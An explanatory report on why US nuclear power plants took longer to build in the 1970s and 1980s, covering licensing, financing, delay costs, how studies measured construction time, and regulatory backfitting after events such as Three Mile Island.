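# Why US nuclear plants took longer to build in the 1970s and 1980s, and what it implies for AI-led development

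## How a US nuclear plant was licensed and built

A nuclear power plant uses the heat of a controlled chain reaction to make steam, which drives a turbine to generate electricity. American utilities were ordering more than 30 reactors a year by 1967, and they returned to about that rate between 1972 and 1974. Many of the resulting plants opened years late. Ehrlich (1979), in *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction*, a background paper for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), found that the total time for planning, licensing and construction had grown from 6 or 7 years to 10 or 11 within about a decade. People who have studied the slowdown disagree about the cause. The proposed causes include safety rules, public hearings, poor management, scarce money and weak demand for electricity, and each could delay a project at different stages.

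The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and required two federal approvals for each reactor. A utility needed a construction permit before it could build, and an operating license before it could load fuel into the finished plant and run it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) granted both until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced it as safety regulator. All the plants of this period went through this two-step process; the NRC added a combined license only in 1989, according to its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*.

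### Who took part

The utility, usually a private company, decided that it needed a plant, chose the site, raised the money and answered to the regulator. It bought the reactor, and the equipment that turned its heat into steam, from one of four vendors: Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox. An architect-engineer, such as Bechtel or Stone & Webster, typically designed everything else, including the buildings, most of the piping and the electrical systems. The constructor, which ran the building site, could be the architect-engineer, the utility or a third firm.

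The reactor vendor supplied the smaller part of a plant. Davis (2018), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 2*, quotes a 1970 AEC report that put the reactor system at 17 percent of a plant's total cost, down from 25 percent three years earlier. The rest varied from plant to plant, partly because utilities combined vendors and architect-engineers in so many ways. For example, the architect-engineer Bechtel was working with all four vendors on reactors under construction or on order in 1981, according to *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*, a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

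Many utilities knew less about their own plants than their contractors did. When NRC staff sent technical questions, these utilities forwarded them to the vendor or architect-engineer and waited for a reply, which slowed the review. Ehrlich says this arrangement was nicknamed the "doctor-patient" relationship.

Those outside the project included the NRC, state agencies, the lenders and shareholders who supplied the capital, and intervenors. A state utility commission set the prices the utility could charge its customers. Intervenors were people, groups or governments that joined a licensing hearing as parties, often to oppose the plant.

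### From planning to commercial operation

Planning took at least a year. The utility forecast demand, hired an architect-engineer to estimate costs, picked a site and a vendor, and prepared its application for a construction permit. The application included a preliminary safety analysis, an environmental report and information for an antitrust check. NRC staff accepted it for review if it contained at least 80 percent of the required information. The NRC aimed to issue a permit about 20 months after accepting the application, but it often missed that target.

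In the safety review, NRC staff asked the utility two rounds of questions, usually several hundred in all, and then wrote a safety evaluation report. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent board of 15 nuclear experts, examined that report in public meetings and gave its opinion in a letter. Meanwhile, other NRC staff drafted an environmental statement. The NRC also considered whether the region would need the electricity and whether the utility could afford to finish the plant. The Environmental Protection Agency had to find the plant's discharges into water acceptable, and the Attorney General ruled on antitrust issues.

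The public hearing came next, before a three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Board. Intervenors could obtain documents from the other side and cross-examine its witnesses. The board could grant or refuse the permit. If the utility asked, the board could also settle the environmental questions first and issue a limited work authorization, which let crews prepare the site while the safety review went on. Objectors could appeal to a higher board, and after that to the NRC's commissioners or the courts. States could rule on everything except radiation, so a utility with a federal permit might still be waiting for state approval.

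Once the permit was granted, the constructor began building the reactor itself. Crews had usually finished the basic housing by about a third of the way through construction. They then set the reactor pressure vessel, the heavy steel container that holds the nuclear fuel, into its mounts and built the pipes, control systems and concrete containment around it. Near the end of construction, the utility applied for the operating license and submitted a final safety analysis. The licensing board held a second hearing only if an interested party requested one. After receiving the license, the utility loaded fuel and started the first chain reaction. The plant entered commercial operation after about six months of testing.

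Studies differ in which part of this process they measure. Ehrlich counted the construction phase from the permit to fuel loading. Measuring from the start of site work to commercial operation can give a longer construction time, since site work often began before the permit and testing followed fuel loading.

### Building with an unfinished design

When the NRC reviewed a reactor for its construction permit, engineers had designed only 30 to 35 percent of it. They designed the rest, and the NRC approved it, during construction.

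This practice dated from the 1950s. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, explain that the AEC wanted companies to try several kinds of reactor and knew too little about any of them to write universal standards, so it judged each application separately. To get a permit, a utility had to give "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". The utility could submit final technical data later, and meanwhile the AEC could investigate open safety questions and require changes. Agency officials knew that people could dispute whether this was wise, but they saw no other way for the country to develop nuclear power quickly.

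By the late 1970s that reasoning had weakened, because commercial designs had become much more alike. The practice continued anyway, in part because a fuller application took utilities more time and money to prepare. Many utilities also believed that the more they told the NRC, the more questions it would ask and the more design changes it would require.

An unfinished design keeps changing after the concrete has set. A constructor might pour a wall in the second year, leaving openings for pipes whose route the engineers don't settle until the fourth. If the pipes then need heavier supports or a different route, workers have to cut into the wall. The change may be needed because the engineers made a mistake, or because the regulator tightened a standard after the wall was poured. Older plants were of limited use as models because reactors kept getting larger. Those completed in 1970 averaged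 604 megawatts, and those due in 1983 averaged 1,105.

Backfitting means that the regulator requires a change to a design it has already approved, or to a plant already built or under construction. Some writers call changes to approved designs "ratcheting" and use "backfitting" only for changes to plants. NRC rules allowed a backfit only if it brought "substantial additional protection", though critics complained that the agency went well beyond this. Rework means tearing out, redesigning or repeating work already done. Backfitting often led to rework, but so did many other things. At the Cook plant in Michigan, Westinghouse had to redesign the ice condensers, a part of the containment system, which Ehrlich classed as a project management problem. The AEC's 1970 report likewise mentions parts that workers had to correct or remake because they fell short of nuclear specifications. In a case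 like that, it is hard to say whether the strict specification or the poor workmanship caused the delay, and much of the later disagreement about regulation concerns such cases.

Utility executives told the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, in 1989 that the second licensing step, the operating license, let the NRC and intervenors back into the process after a plant was built, when changes are very costly. At Diablo Canyon in California, the NRC's predecessor had issued permits without knowing of an earthquake fault about two miles away, and in 1979 a virtually completed reactor stood idle while the NRC reviewed the fault a second time. But Ehrlich found that operating license hearings were rarely a major source of delay unless significant new information had come to light, because the NRC normally timed its review to end when construction did.

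### Paying for a plant before it ran

By the late 1970s, a large reactor cost more than $1.2 billion. Utilities borrowed much of the money and had to pay interest on it for years before the plant earned anything.

The reason was how states set electricity prices. A state commission let a utility charge enough to cover its operating costs plus a return on its "rate base", roughly the capital it had invested in serving the public. Commissions had traditionally included only investments that were "used and useful", which in practice excluded a plant until it was running. During construction, the utility instead added the cost of the capital tied up in the plant to the plant's recorded cost. Customers then paid off that total over the plant's working life, with a return on the unpaid balance.

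GAO's *Construction Work In Progress Issue Needs Improved Regulatory Response* (1980) gives the example of a utility with $1 billion of capital, on which it must pay lenders and shareholders 11.3 percent a year, or $113 million. Of that capital, $225 million is invested in unfinished plants. If the commission leaves this sum out of the rate base, customers pay 11.3 percent on the other $775 million, or about $88 million. The utility records the remaining $25 million both as part of the cost of the new plant and as income for the year, although it receives no cash for it until the plant opens. The Office of Technology Assessment found that these paper earnings had come to make up almost half of utilities' reported return on equity.

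By late 1979, 33 state commissions were letting utilities charge customers for at least some construction spending before a plant opened. The amounts and conditions varied widely, and consumer groups objected that current customers were paying for plants that might never serve them. Even after a plant opened, a utility could not be sure of recovering its full cost, because a commission could disallow some of it.

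Financing adds to a plant's final cost, so analysts often compare plants by their overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built instantly, with no interest or price increases. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated how construction time affects the final cost of a plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion, assuming 7 percent general inflation, nuclear labor and component costs rising 2 percentage points faster than that, and 12 percent interest. The plant would cost $2.23 billion if built in 8 years and $3.33 billion if built in 12. Most of the difference is general inflation. In constant dollars, the figures are $1.30 billion and $1.48 billion, so the four extra years raise the plant's real cost by about 14 percent, even with no design changes.

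### What a month of delay cost

Ehrlich estimated that a month's delay to an 1,100-megawatt reactor planned in 1976 and expected to open in 1987 cost $8.9 million during licensing and $10.6 million during construction.

| Cost of one month's delay | Before the construction permit | After the construction permit |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement electricity | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Price rises on work still to be done | $6.1 million | $2.7 million |
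| Interest on money already spent | $0.3 million | $5.4 million |
| Total | $8.9 million | $10.6 million |

The totals are close, but they consist of different costs. Before the permit, the utility has spent little and so pays little interest, and most of the cost of delay is inflation in the price of a plant it has yet to build. Ehrlich conceded that this inflation need not be a real loss, because customers will eventually pay the higher price in dollars that are worth less. Excluding inflation, a month's delay costs about $2.8 million during licensing and $7.9 million during construction. (The true gap is narrower, because part of any interest rate also compensates for inflation.) The figure for replacement electricity is also uncertain. Ehrlich assumed that the utility would keep running old oil-burning plants and that the price of oil would rise 2 percent a year faster than inflation.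 The figure falls to zero without that extra rise and reaches $8 million a month under the most expensive assumptions.

The interest charge depends on how much the utility has already spent. Ehrlich gives the example of a $1.32 billion plant that is 40 percent complete and financed at 9 percent interest. Halting work for a year costs about $48 million in interest, or $4 million a month. By the same arithmetic, a halt at 90 percent complete costs nearly $9 million a month.

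## How much longer construction took

Plants begun in 1970 and 1971 took an average of 11 years to build, almost three and a half years longer than plants begun in 1966 and 1967. Both figures come from *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986), by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy. The EIA used progress reports that utilities had filed with the government since the mid-1960s. Each utility reported when construction began and when it expected the plant to enter commercial operation, and updated the expected date as work went on. The averages below cover 75 plants and measure the time from the start of site work to commercial operation.

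| Construction began | Plants | Estimate at start (months) | Estimate at 50% complete | Estimate at 75% complete | Estimate at 90% complete | Actual time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 52 | 65 | 76 | 82 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 55 | 72 | 83 | 91 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 59 | 92 | 97 | 110 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 65 | 96 | 107 | 115 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 68 | 105 | 117 | 123 | 132 |
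| 1976–77 | 5 | 74 | 95 | 97 | 100 | 112 |

Actual construction time rose by 45 percent between the plants begun in 1966–67 and those begun in 1970–71. It then stayed at about 11 years before falling for the last group. Utilities' first estimates rose more slowly and kept rising after actual times had leveled off. The gap between estimated and actual times was widest for the plants begun in 1970–71. Their owners expected to finish in just under five years, but construction ran an average of 73 months over, so it took more than twice as long as planned.

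Utilities raised their estimates as work went on, but the estimates were still too low near the end. When the 1970–71 plants were 90 percent complete, their owners expected construction to take 110 months in total, which was 22 months too few. In the other groups, estimates at that stage were 9 to 16 months too low. The true error for plants begun after 1973 was probably larger than the table suggests. Eight of those 19 plants were only about 90 percent complete in 1986, and EIA took their owners' latest estimates as the actual times, so those eight add almost nothing to the measured error.

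Utilities also underestimated how much labor and material their plants would need, so part of the problem may be that plants reported as 90 percent complete were less finished than that. For the 1970–71 group, the estimated overnight cost at that stage was $1,105 per kilowatt of capacity, in 1982 dollars, and the final figure was $1,407. If utilities measured progress by spending, a plant they reported as 90 percent complete was about 71 percent complete.

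### Other measures of the slowdown

Ehrlich finished the CBO paper in early 1979, just before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on March 28. By then total lead time had grown by about four years, and construction accounted for about two and a half of those years. Reactors completed in the early 1970s had taken about five years to build, and those due in the next several years would take about seven and a half.

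*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), a study of 349 reactors in seven countries, found a much larger increase. In its US comparison, as reported in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026), reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and opened afterward had a median construction time 2.2 times that of reactors finished before it, and a median overnight cost 2.8 times as high.

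The study mainly examined overnight cost, which by definition excludes the effect of time. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) criticized it for this in *A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*. Almost all the modern reactor programs that researchers had analyzed in detail had much longer construction times.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | How plants are grouped | Increase |
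|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | Start of site work | Commercial operation | Year construction began | 91 to 132 months |
| Ehrlich, construction only | Construction permit | Fuel loading | Year of completion, actual or expected | About 5 to 7.5 years |
| Ehrlich, total lead time | Planning | Completion | Change over about a decade | 6–7 to 10–11 years |
| Lovering and colleagues, as reported by Pielke | Start of construction | Completion | Finished before or after the accident | Median 2.2 times as long |

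These results look inconsistent, but most of the differences come from how each study measured time and which plants it counted.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The 1966–67 plants in the EIA table took more than seven and a half years to build, opening around 1974 on average, while Ehrlich gives about five years for reactors completed in the early 1970s. The samples differ somewhat, because EIA left out "turnkey" plants, which vendors sold to utilities at a fixed price. But much of the gap arises because Ehrlich counted only the time from the permit to fuel loading, which leaves out final testing and any construction before the permit. According to EIA, utilities could do substantial work before receiving a permit until the mid-1970s, and at some plants crews had already put in 20 percent of the total labor hours when the permit came.

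Measuring construction time from the permit can therefore exaggerate the slowdown. Once utilities had to leave more of the early work until after the permit, that work counted as construction time. The measured time would have gone up even if crews had kept building at the same speed.

Measuring from an earlier date includes licensing, which slowed sharply at the start of the 1970s. Ehrlich reports that reviews averaged 10 months for construction permits issued in 1967 and 35 months for those issued in 1972. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, compared reviews before and after July 1971, when a federal appeals court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the AEC had to prepare its own environmental impact statements. Reviews that ended before the ruling averaged 14 months, those already under way averaged 40, and those that began later averaged 33. Review times had been rising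 since the late 1960s, so Benson concluded that the ruling could not explain the whole increase.

Operating license reviews also grew longer, from an average of 21 months for licenses issued before the ruling to 46 months for reviews it interrupted. These months don't simply add to the total, because the reviews mostly took place while crews were still building. A slow review may have delayed a plant, or the review may have lasted longer because the plant was late.

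Some researchers measure from an even earlier date, when a utility announces a plant. EIA decided against this because a design could still change substantially during the regulator's review. The longer measure is better for judging how long the country waited for a new plant, but it doesn't isolate how quickly crews built because it includes time before construction. It will also show a larger slowdown in the early 1970s than the EIA table does.

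### Sorting plants by when they finished

The Three Mile Island accident looks most important when researchers compare plants finished before it with plants finished after it. Based on this pattern, Ted Nordhaus, one of the study's three authors, wrote in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that construction delays "increased dramatically" after the accident. Plants under construction at the time made up about a third of the US fleet.

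This comparison is flawed because it groups plants by whether they had opened by March 1979. Among plants begun in the same year, the slower ones finish later, so the "after" group includes many slow plants, whatever made them slow.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose utilities begin two plants every January from 1966 to 1977, one that takes 6 years to build and one that takes 12. By the time of the accident in March 1979, ten of the 24 plants have opened, eight of them fast and two slow, and their median construction time is 6 years. Of the 14 that open later, ten are slow, so the median is 12 years. The median doubles even though construction never slowed and the accident had no effect.

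The owner of Diablo Canyon 1 in California began building the reactor in 1968 and had virtually completed it by 1979. More than ten years of its construction time came before the Three Mile Island accident, but all of it is counted in the "after" group in a before-and-after comparison.

Construction times also rose when EIA grouped plants by the year construction started, so the slowdown was not just a result of how the plants were sorted. The comparison with pre-accident plants also includes plants that opened before any in the EIA table. Pielke puts construction times at 40 to 60 months for plants completed in the 1960s. Including such early plants lowers the "before" median and raises the ratio of "after" to "before".

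Grouping by starting year has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show when the delays happened. The 1970–71 plants opened, on average, around the beginning of 1982. A few were running before the accident, but most were still under construction, and the accident may have delayed those by months or years. The level averages after 1970 don't rule this out. If plants begun in 1970 and 1975 had both lost two years to the accident, the table would look about the same.

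### Plants missing from the averages

The averages are also level partly because of which plants EIA left out. It included only plants due to open by the end of 1986, because it did not trust the estimates for less finished ones. A plant begun in January 1976 could therefore take at most 132 months and still be counted, and one begun at the end of 1977 could take about 108. The five plants begun in 1976–77 averaged 112 months, so the apparent improvement is little evidence that construction got faster. The cutoff also affects the 1974–75 group, where the limit fell from 156 months to about 132 and the average was 132.

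EIA warned that it might have sampled too many "good" units. Its other explanation was that the industry had learned to deal with the regulatory process. The averages alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The EIA table leaves out many plants. Ehrlich counted 90 reactors under construction in November 1978, but the table has only 38 plants begun in 1970 or later, and some of those had already opened by 1978. Many of the 90 opened after 1986 or never opened. Benson notes that utilities abandoned many reactors in the 1980s because of high interest rates, lower forecasts of demand and costs far over budget. A canceled plant has no completion date, so averages of construction time exclude it, however many years its owner spent on it.

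The range is much wider with the plants that opened later. By the late 1970s, according to Pielke, reactors routinely took 150 to 200 months, and several took more than 250, or over 20 years. A plant begun in 1975 that took 150 months would have opened in 1987 or 1988, too late for the EIA table. The most extreme case is Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee. Ehrlich listed the Watts Bar project among those delayed by parts shortages in the 1970s. The second reactor started up only in 2016, after the Tennessee Valley Authority decided in 2007 to finish it, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. Because the reactor was left unfinished for so long, its total construction time is a poor measure of how fast crews could build. A few such cases can raise an average considerably, which is a good reason to use medians.

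Delays varied too much between plants for national conditions alone to explain them. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took only six years to build, even though it was under construction at the time of the accident, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Even before the accident, 16 of the 84 reactors whose schedules Ehrlich examined in August 1977 had no reported slippage, while the four planned at the Harris site in North Carolina had slipped by an average of 54 months.

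### How much came before Three Mile Island

The slowdown began about a decade before the Three Mile Island accident. Ehrlich measured the time from permit application to fuel loading for reactors that had loaded fuel by October 1977, too early for the accident to have delayed them. The average was 62 months for permits issued in 1966, 70 months for 1967 and 82 months for 1968. Longer permit reviews account for about 7 of the 20 extra months, and slower construction for the other 13. The averages for later permits are less regular, at 72 months for 1970 and 93 for 1971, and the 1971 figure covers only three reactors.

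Reactors still under construction were also well behind schedule before the accident. By August 1977, the 84 reactors in Ehrlich's sample had slipped by an average of 26 months. They were only 27 percent complete on average, which left much room for further delay. Utilities had also come to expect slower construction. Their first estimates in the EIA table, all made by 1977, rose from 52 months to 74.

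About half of the 73 months of slippage at plants begun in 1970–71, and possibly more, seems to have had nothing to do with the Three Mile Island accident. When these plants were 75 percent complete, their owners expected construction to take 97 months in total, 38 months more than they had first planned. On that schedule, a plant begun in the middle of the two-year period would have opened in early 1979. Since a quarter of the work remained, its owner must have made the estimate well before the accident. This calculation uses averages, and individual plants will have differed.

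The other 35 months came during the last quarter of the work, which for many of these plants included the accident and the years after it. Some of that time was directly connected to the accident. Benson recounts that the NRC moved staff from licensing to the emergency and the review of its rules, which paused licensing until February 1980. The pause delayed finished plants by 11 months at most. A plant still under construction could lose more time if the NRC's new requirements meant changing completed work.

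## Rule changes during construction

Regulators were changing the requirements for unfinished plants well before the Three Mile Island accident. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* (Davis, 2018) notes that the AEC's report on the nuclear industry in 1971 already listed backfitting among the main causes of rising costs, along with late deliveries, scarce skilled labor, licensing delays and higher prices. Regulatory documents from the period show what changed and why, but they are less useful for measuring delay because the NRC kept no full list of its backfits or their costs.

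### How a new requirement reached an unfinished plant

Plants had to satisfy two levels of requirements. The formal regulations had the force of law, but most were general. They called for protection against fire, for example, but until the mid-1970s no NRC document described what a utility had to do to provide it. NRC staff filled in the details in their own documents. Regulatory guides described methods the staff would accept, the Standard Review Plan set out how they would judge a license application, and bulletins alerted utilities to newly discovered problems.

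A utility could officially ignore this guidance and meet the regulations another way, but it had to persuade the staff that its alternative was good enough, so in practice the guidance worked much like a rule. *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (GAO, 1985) examined 29 backfits in detail. Seven came from new or revised regulations and 22 came from staff documents. The NRC's most senior staff official said publicly that the agency had as many as 87 ways of sending utilities new requirements.

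This system was especially hard on plants under construction. A utility applied for its operating license two or three years before it expected to finish, when its construction permit was already several years old. NRC staff judged the application by their latest guidance rather than the guidance the utility had agreed to follow when it got the permit. The utility could contest a new request, but an idle plant usually cost more than the change, so most utilities gave in. Senior NRC officials acknowledged to GAO that the agency used this pressure to encourage utilities to accept backfits.

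Regulatory guidance grew quickly in the 1970s. Pielke reports that Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, counted 21 regulatory guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978. (Komanoff opposed nuclear power at the time but now supports it, as he explains in *Nuclear Power* (2026).) Benson counted only guides on the design or construction of power plants, and found that new guides peaked at 36 in 1973 and revisions at 30 in 1978. A revised guide can be worse for an unfinished plant than a new guide, because crews may already have built to the old version.

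These counts probably overstate how much the requirements changed. The AEC published its first guides in November 1970, so the total had to start low. Benson notes that many early guides may have explained regulations that utilities already had to follow. A count also gives a minor clarification the same weight as a demand for new equipment. Amendments to the final safety analysis in a utility's operating license application are a more direct sign of redesign, and Benson found that the number per reactor rose from the late 1960s onward. Utilities also changed designs for their own reasons, so some of these amendments had nothing to do with the NRC.

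### Emergency cooling and environmental review

Two of the first big rule changes came within weeks of each other in 1971, and one concerned emergency cooling. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system must add more before the fuel melts. By the late 1960s, reactors had become so large that AEC experts no longer trusted the containment building to hold a melted core. Protecting the public therefore depended heavily on the emergency system, which nobody had tested at full scale.

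In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at an AEC site in Idaho ran tests on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for the core of a power reactor. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the calculations that the AEC had been using to predict that emergency cooling systems would work. They did not show that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

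The AEC responded in June 1971 with interim criteria, which in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate. Critics called the criteria vague, and the AEC then held 135 days of hearings over a year and a half. Walker and Wellock describe the resulting changes to the criteria as small but important. The final rule applied to reactors that already had licenses, which Benson says was rare for a major new requirement. Some reactors had to run at lower power to meet the limits, which reduced the electricity they produced but didn't require crews to rebuild anything.

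The other change came from the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970 and required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC interpreted the law narrowly. It planned to rely on other agencies' assessments, and its licensing boards would consider environmental issues only if a party raised them. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction in Maryland, sued the AEC and won on July 23, 1971. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971), the judges wrote that the agency could not simply "sit back, like an umpire" and had to weigh the environmental harm from each plant against the benefits itself.

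The ruling covered plants that were already well advanced. The AEC estimated that it affected 66 license applications for 97 reactors, along with 15 reactors that already had operating licenses of some kind. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* (Davis, 2019) attributes a 17-month halt in major licensing actions, which ended in May 1972, to the ruling. But the halt must have begun around the end of 1970, about seven months before the ruling. In its 1971 report, the AEC also attributed the growing burden to the surge in reactor orders, two new environmental laws, and longer and more frequent public hearings.

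Architect-engineers expected the environmental work to add two years to every new project. By 1973, according to the AEC, environmental reviews for construction permits took less than ten months on average. Most of this time came before the permit, so it lengthened total lead time more than construction time. The exceptions were plants like Calvert Cliffs, whose owners were already waiting for operating licenses. Even then, construction could continue during a review. In April 1972, a federal appeals court rejected as premature a request to halt construction of another plant until the AEC finished its environmental review, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Coalition for Safe Nuclear Power v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1972).

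Environmental disputes added some physical work. Nuclear plants released warm water that could harm fish, and utilities at first resisted paying for cooling towers or ponds. Walker and Wellock found that the utilities changed their minds when lawsuits and postponements began to look more expensive than the equipment. By 1971, most plants under construction or planned on inland waterways included cooling towers or ponds.

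### The Browns Ferry fire

In March 1975, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the insulation around electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for seven hours and disabled critical safety systems before the operators managed to shut the plant down safely. Nuclear plants depend on backups for important equipment, but the fire showed that a single accident could disable a safety system and its backup together, for example if their cables ran through the same space.

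NRC staff issued detailed fire protection standards in 1976 and strongly encouraged the owners of operating plants to adopt them. Many utilities agreed to make extensive modifications, but some issues at about 20 plants remained unsettled. The NRC therefore adopted a formal rule in 1980, known as Appendix R, that was stricter than the 1976 standards in some respects. Utilities already modifying their plants to meet the 1976 standards had to work out new agreements with the NRC, and people in the industry called such changes "backfits to backfits".

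Appendix R, the NRC's fire protection rule, applied only to plants that had operating licenses by January 1979. For plants still under construction, NRC staff wrote separate guidance in the Standard Review Plan, which did not state precisely what counted as adequate protection. As late as 1985, ten years after the Browns Ferry fire, GAO found that utilities and NRC staff were still discussing what new plants had to do. A utility that began building in 1970 would have designed its cable routes under the general criteria, received detailed standards in 1976, and then had to negotiate over them until the plant opened.

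Compliance could be expensive. To meet new fire, security and flooding requirements, the owner of one three-reactor plant put up a $65 million building to house a second means of shutting down the reactors.

### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident began with a fairly minor fault, a valve that stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Regulators had assumed that the most likely cause of such an accident was a break in a large pipe, and had paid less attention to small leaks, operator training and confusing control rooms. After the accident, the NRC revised its requirements in all these areas, and Congress pressed it to improve emergency planning.

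The NRC set out its response in an action plan in May 1980 (NUREG-0660) and clarified what utilities had to do that November (NUREG-0737). It had resumed issuing licenses to load fuel and test at low power in February 1980, but it did not issue another full-power license until August, when it licensed North Anna 2 in Virginia. A finished plant could therefore have waited up to 17 months to run normally.

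Some of the new requirements changed while utilities were carrying them out. In September 1979, the NRC told utilities to have an emergency operations facility working by January 1981. This was a building away from the reactor where officials could coordinate their response to an accident. In January 1980, the NRC advised putting it within a mile of the plant, but that November it decided the building should be more than five miles away. Two utilities told GAO that they had already finished theirs. They kept those buildings but had to add radiation shielding, at an expected cost of $2 million to $3 million per plant.

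The NRC also imposed some requirements before the technology to meet them existed. In 1980, it ordered the owners of 53 reactors to install instruments by January 1982 that would show how much water was in the reactor. It had done no detailed technical analysis and did not know whether engineers could build such instruments. Two utilities met the deadline, and the NRC rejected one of their systems. By the end of 1983, 21 reactors had the instruments but none was using them. Installation could involve drilling holes in reactor piping and adding up to 200 feet of new pipe. Leaks at one plant caused a ten-day shutdown. The NRC still concluded in a 1982 review that the instruments would bring substantial safety benefits, but two members of its independent advisory committee thought an ambiguous reading could mislead operators in an accident.

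Three Mile Island was not the main source of backfitting costs, at least at older plants. Utilities told the NRC that by the end of 1982 they had spent an average of $57.7 million on backfits at each of 35 operating reactors. Requirements from the accident accounted for $14.9 million of this, or about a quarter. These figures are self-reported and mix dollars from different years. The utilities also expected to spend about $37 million more per plant, which they did not divide by cause. The figures exclude plants that had not yet opened, which may have had a different mix of changes.

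### What one change involved

A short NRC document could create a lot of work, as happened with pipe supports. The pipes that carry cooling water to and from a reactor hang from beams and brackets, many bolted to concrete, that are meant to keep the pipes from breaking in an earthquake. In 1979, the NRC began to suspect that builders had put some supports in the wrong places or attached them badly. Inspections found many differences between the pipes in the plants and the drawings that utilities had used to get their licenses. The NRC then issued two bulletins requiring all utilities to inspect their piping and correct any faults.

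At a plant under construction, workers would typically begin by measuring where each pipe and support actually was. Engineers then repeated the earthquake calculations using those positions. If a support failed the check, they designed a stronger one or moved it. Crews removed the old support, sometimes after taking out cable trays or ducts that other crews had since installed around it. They drilled new holes in the concrete, attached the new support, and put back whatever they had taken out. Inspectors checked the bolts and welds. Finally, the utility revised its drawings and calculations and reported to the NRC. Moving one support changes the load on others nearby, so a single correction could require engineers to repeat the calculations.

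One utility told GAO that it had found real problems and made its plant considerably safer, while another spent more than $3 million studying its anchor bolts and found nothing wrong. Stronger supports also made plants harder to maintain. Some used snubbers, devices like a car's shock absorbers, which workers had to inspect and test regularly, often next to highly radioactive pipes. Extra supports also made equipment harder to reach.

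It is debatable whether the bulletins changed the rules. The NRC intended them to make plants match the designs it had already approved, so some NRC officials did not consider them backfits. The utilities and others at the NRC argued that they were backfits for any plant with no known fault, since its owner now had to prove something its license had not required it to prove.

### How delay could lead to more delay

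NRC staff applied their latest guidance when construction was nearly over, so a plant that took longer to build faced more changes, which delayed it further. A simple model illustrates this effect, but it is not an estimate for any real plant.

Suppose a plant would take T0 months to build if the rules stayed the same, and that each month under construction brings rule changes that add f months of work. If construction lasts T months in total, the changes add f × T months, so

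T = T0 + fT, which gives T = T0/(1 − f).

If a plant needs 60 months and f is 0.3, changes made during those 60 months add 18 months of work. Changes made during those 18 months add 5.4 more, then another 1.6, and so on. The total approaches 86 months. If f is 0.5, the total is 120 months, twice the original time.

| Extra months of work per month of construction (f) | Total construction time | Delay from a 12-month strike |
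|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 months | 12 months |
| 0.3 | 86 months | 17 months |
| 0.5 | 120 months | 24 months |
| 0.6 | 150 months | 30 months |

The last column shows that changing rules also make other delays worse, because a strike, late delivery or management mistake leaves the plant unfinished for longer while new requirements keep arriving.

This makes it hard to divide up the blame. The plants begun in 1970–71 were supposed to take 59 months and took 132. For rule changes to explain the whole overrun, f would have to be about 0.55. If f was 0.3, rule changes would account for about 40 of the 73 extra months, and other problems would account directly for the remaining 33. Fixed rules would have saved those 40 months, but avoiding the other problems would have saved 48, because a shorter construction period would also have meant fewer rule changes. These savings add up to 88 months, more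 than the whole overrun, so two analysts could each be right in blaming a different cause for more than half of the delay.

The model treats f as constant, but requirements came in bursts after accidents and court rulings. It also leaves out differences between changes. A change to finished work takes longer than a change to a drawing, and some changes cause no delay because crews can work on them while something else is holding up the plant.

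One way to break the cycle is to settle the design before construction starts. The AEC endorsed standard designs in May 1972, and in March 1973 it offered utilities three ways to use them. A vendor could get approval for a design that many utilities would then use, several utilities could get a single review for identical plants, or a manufacturer could build standard reactors in a factory and ship them to their sites. The AEC also capped reactor size at about 1,300 megawatts. Some vendors disliked fixing designs. According to Davis, Combustion Engineering was the most strongly opposed because it believed it could beat Westinghouse by improving its reactors. Benson found that plants built to standard designs, such as Palo Verde in Arizona, needed fewer amendments to their safety analyses than others of their time. There were too few such plants to support a firm conclusion.

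### The backfit rule

The AEC proposed the backfit rule in April 1969 and adopted it in March 1970. The rule could have limited changes of this kind, but it included no method for deciding whether a change met its test of "substantial additional protection".

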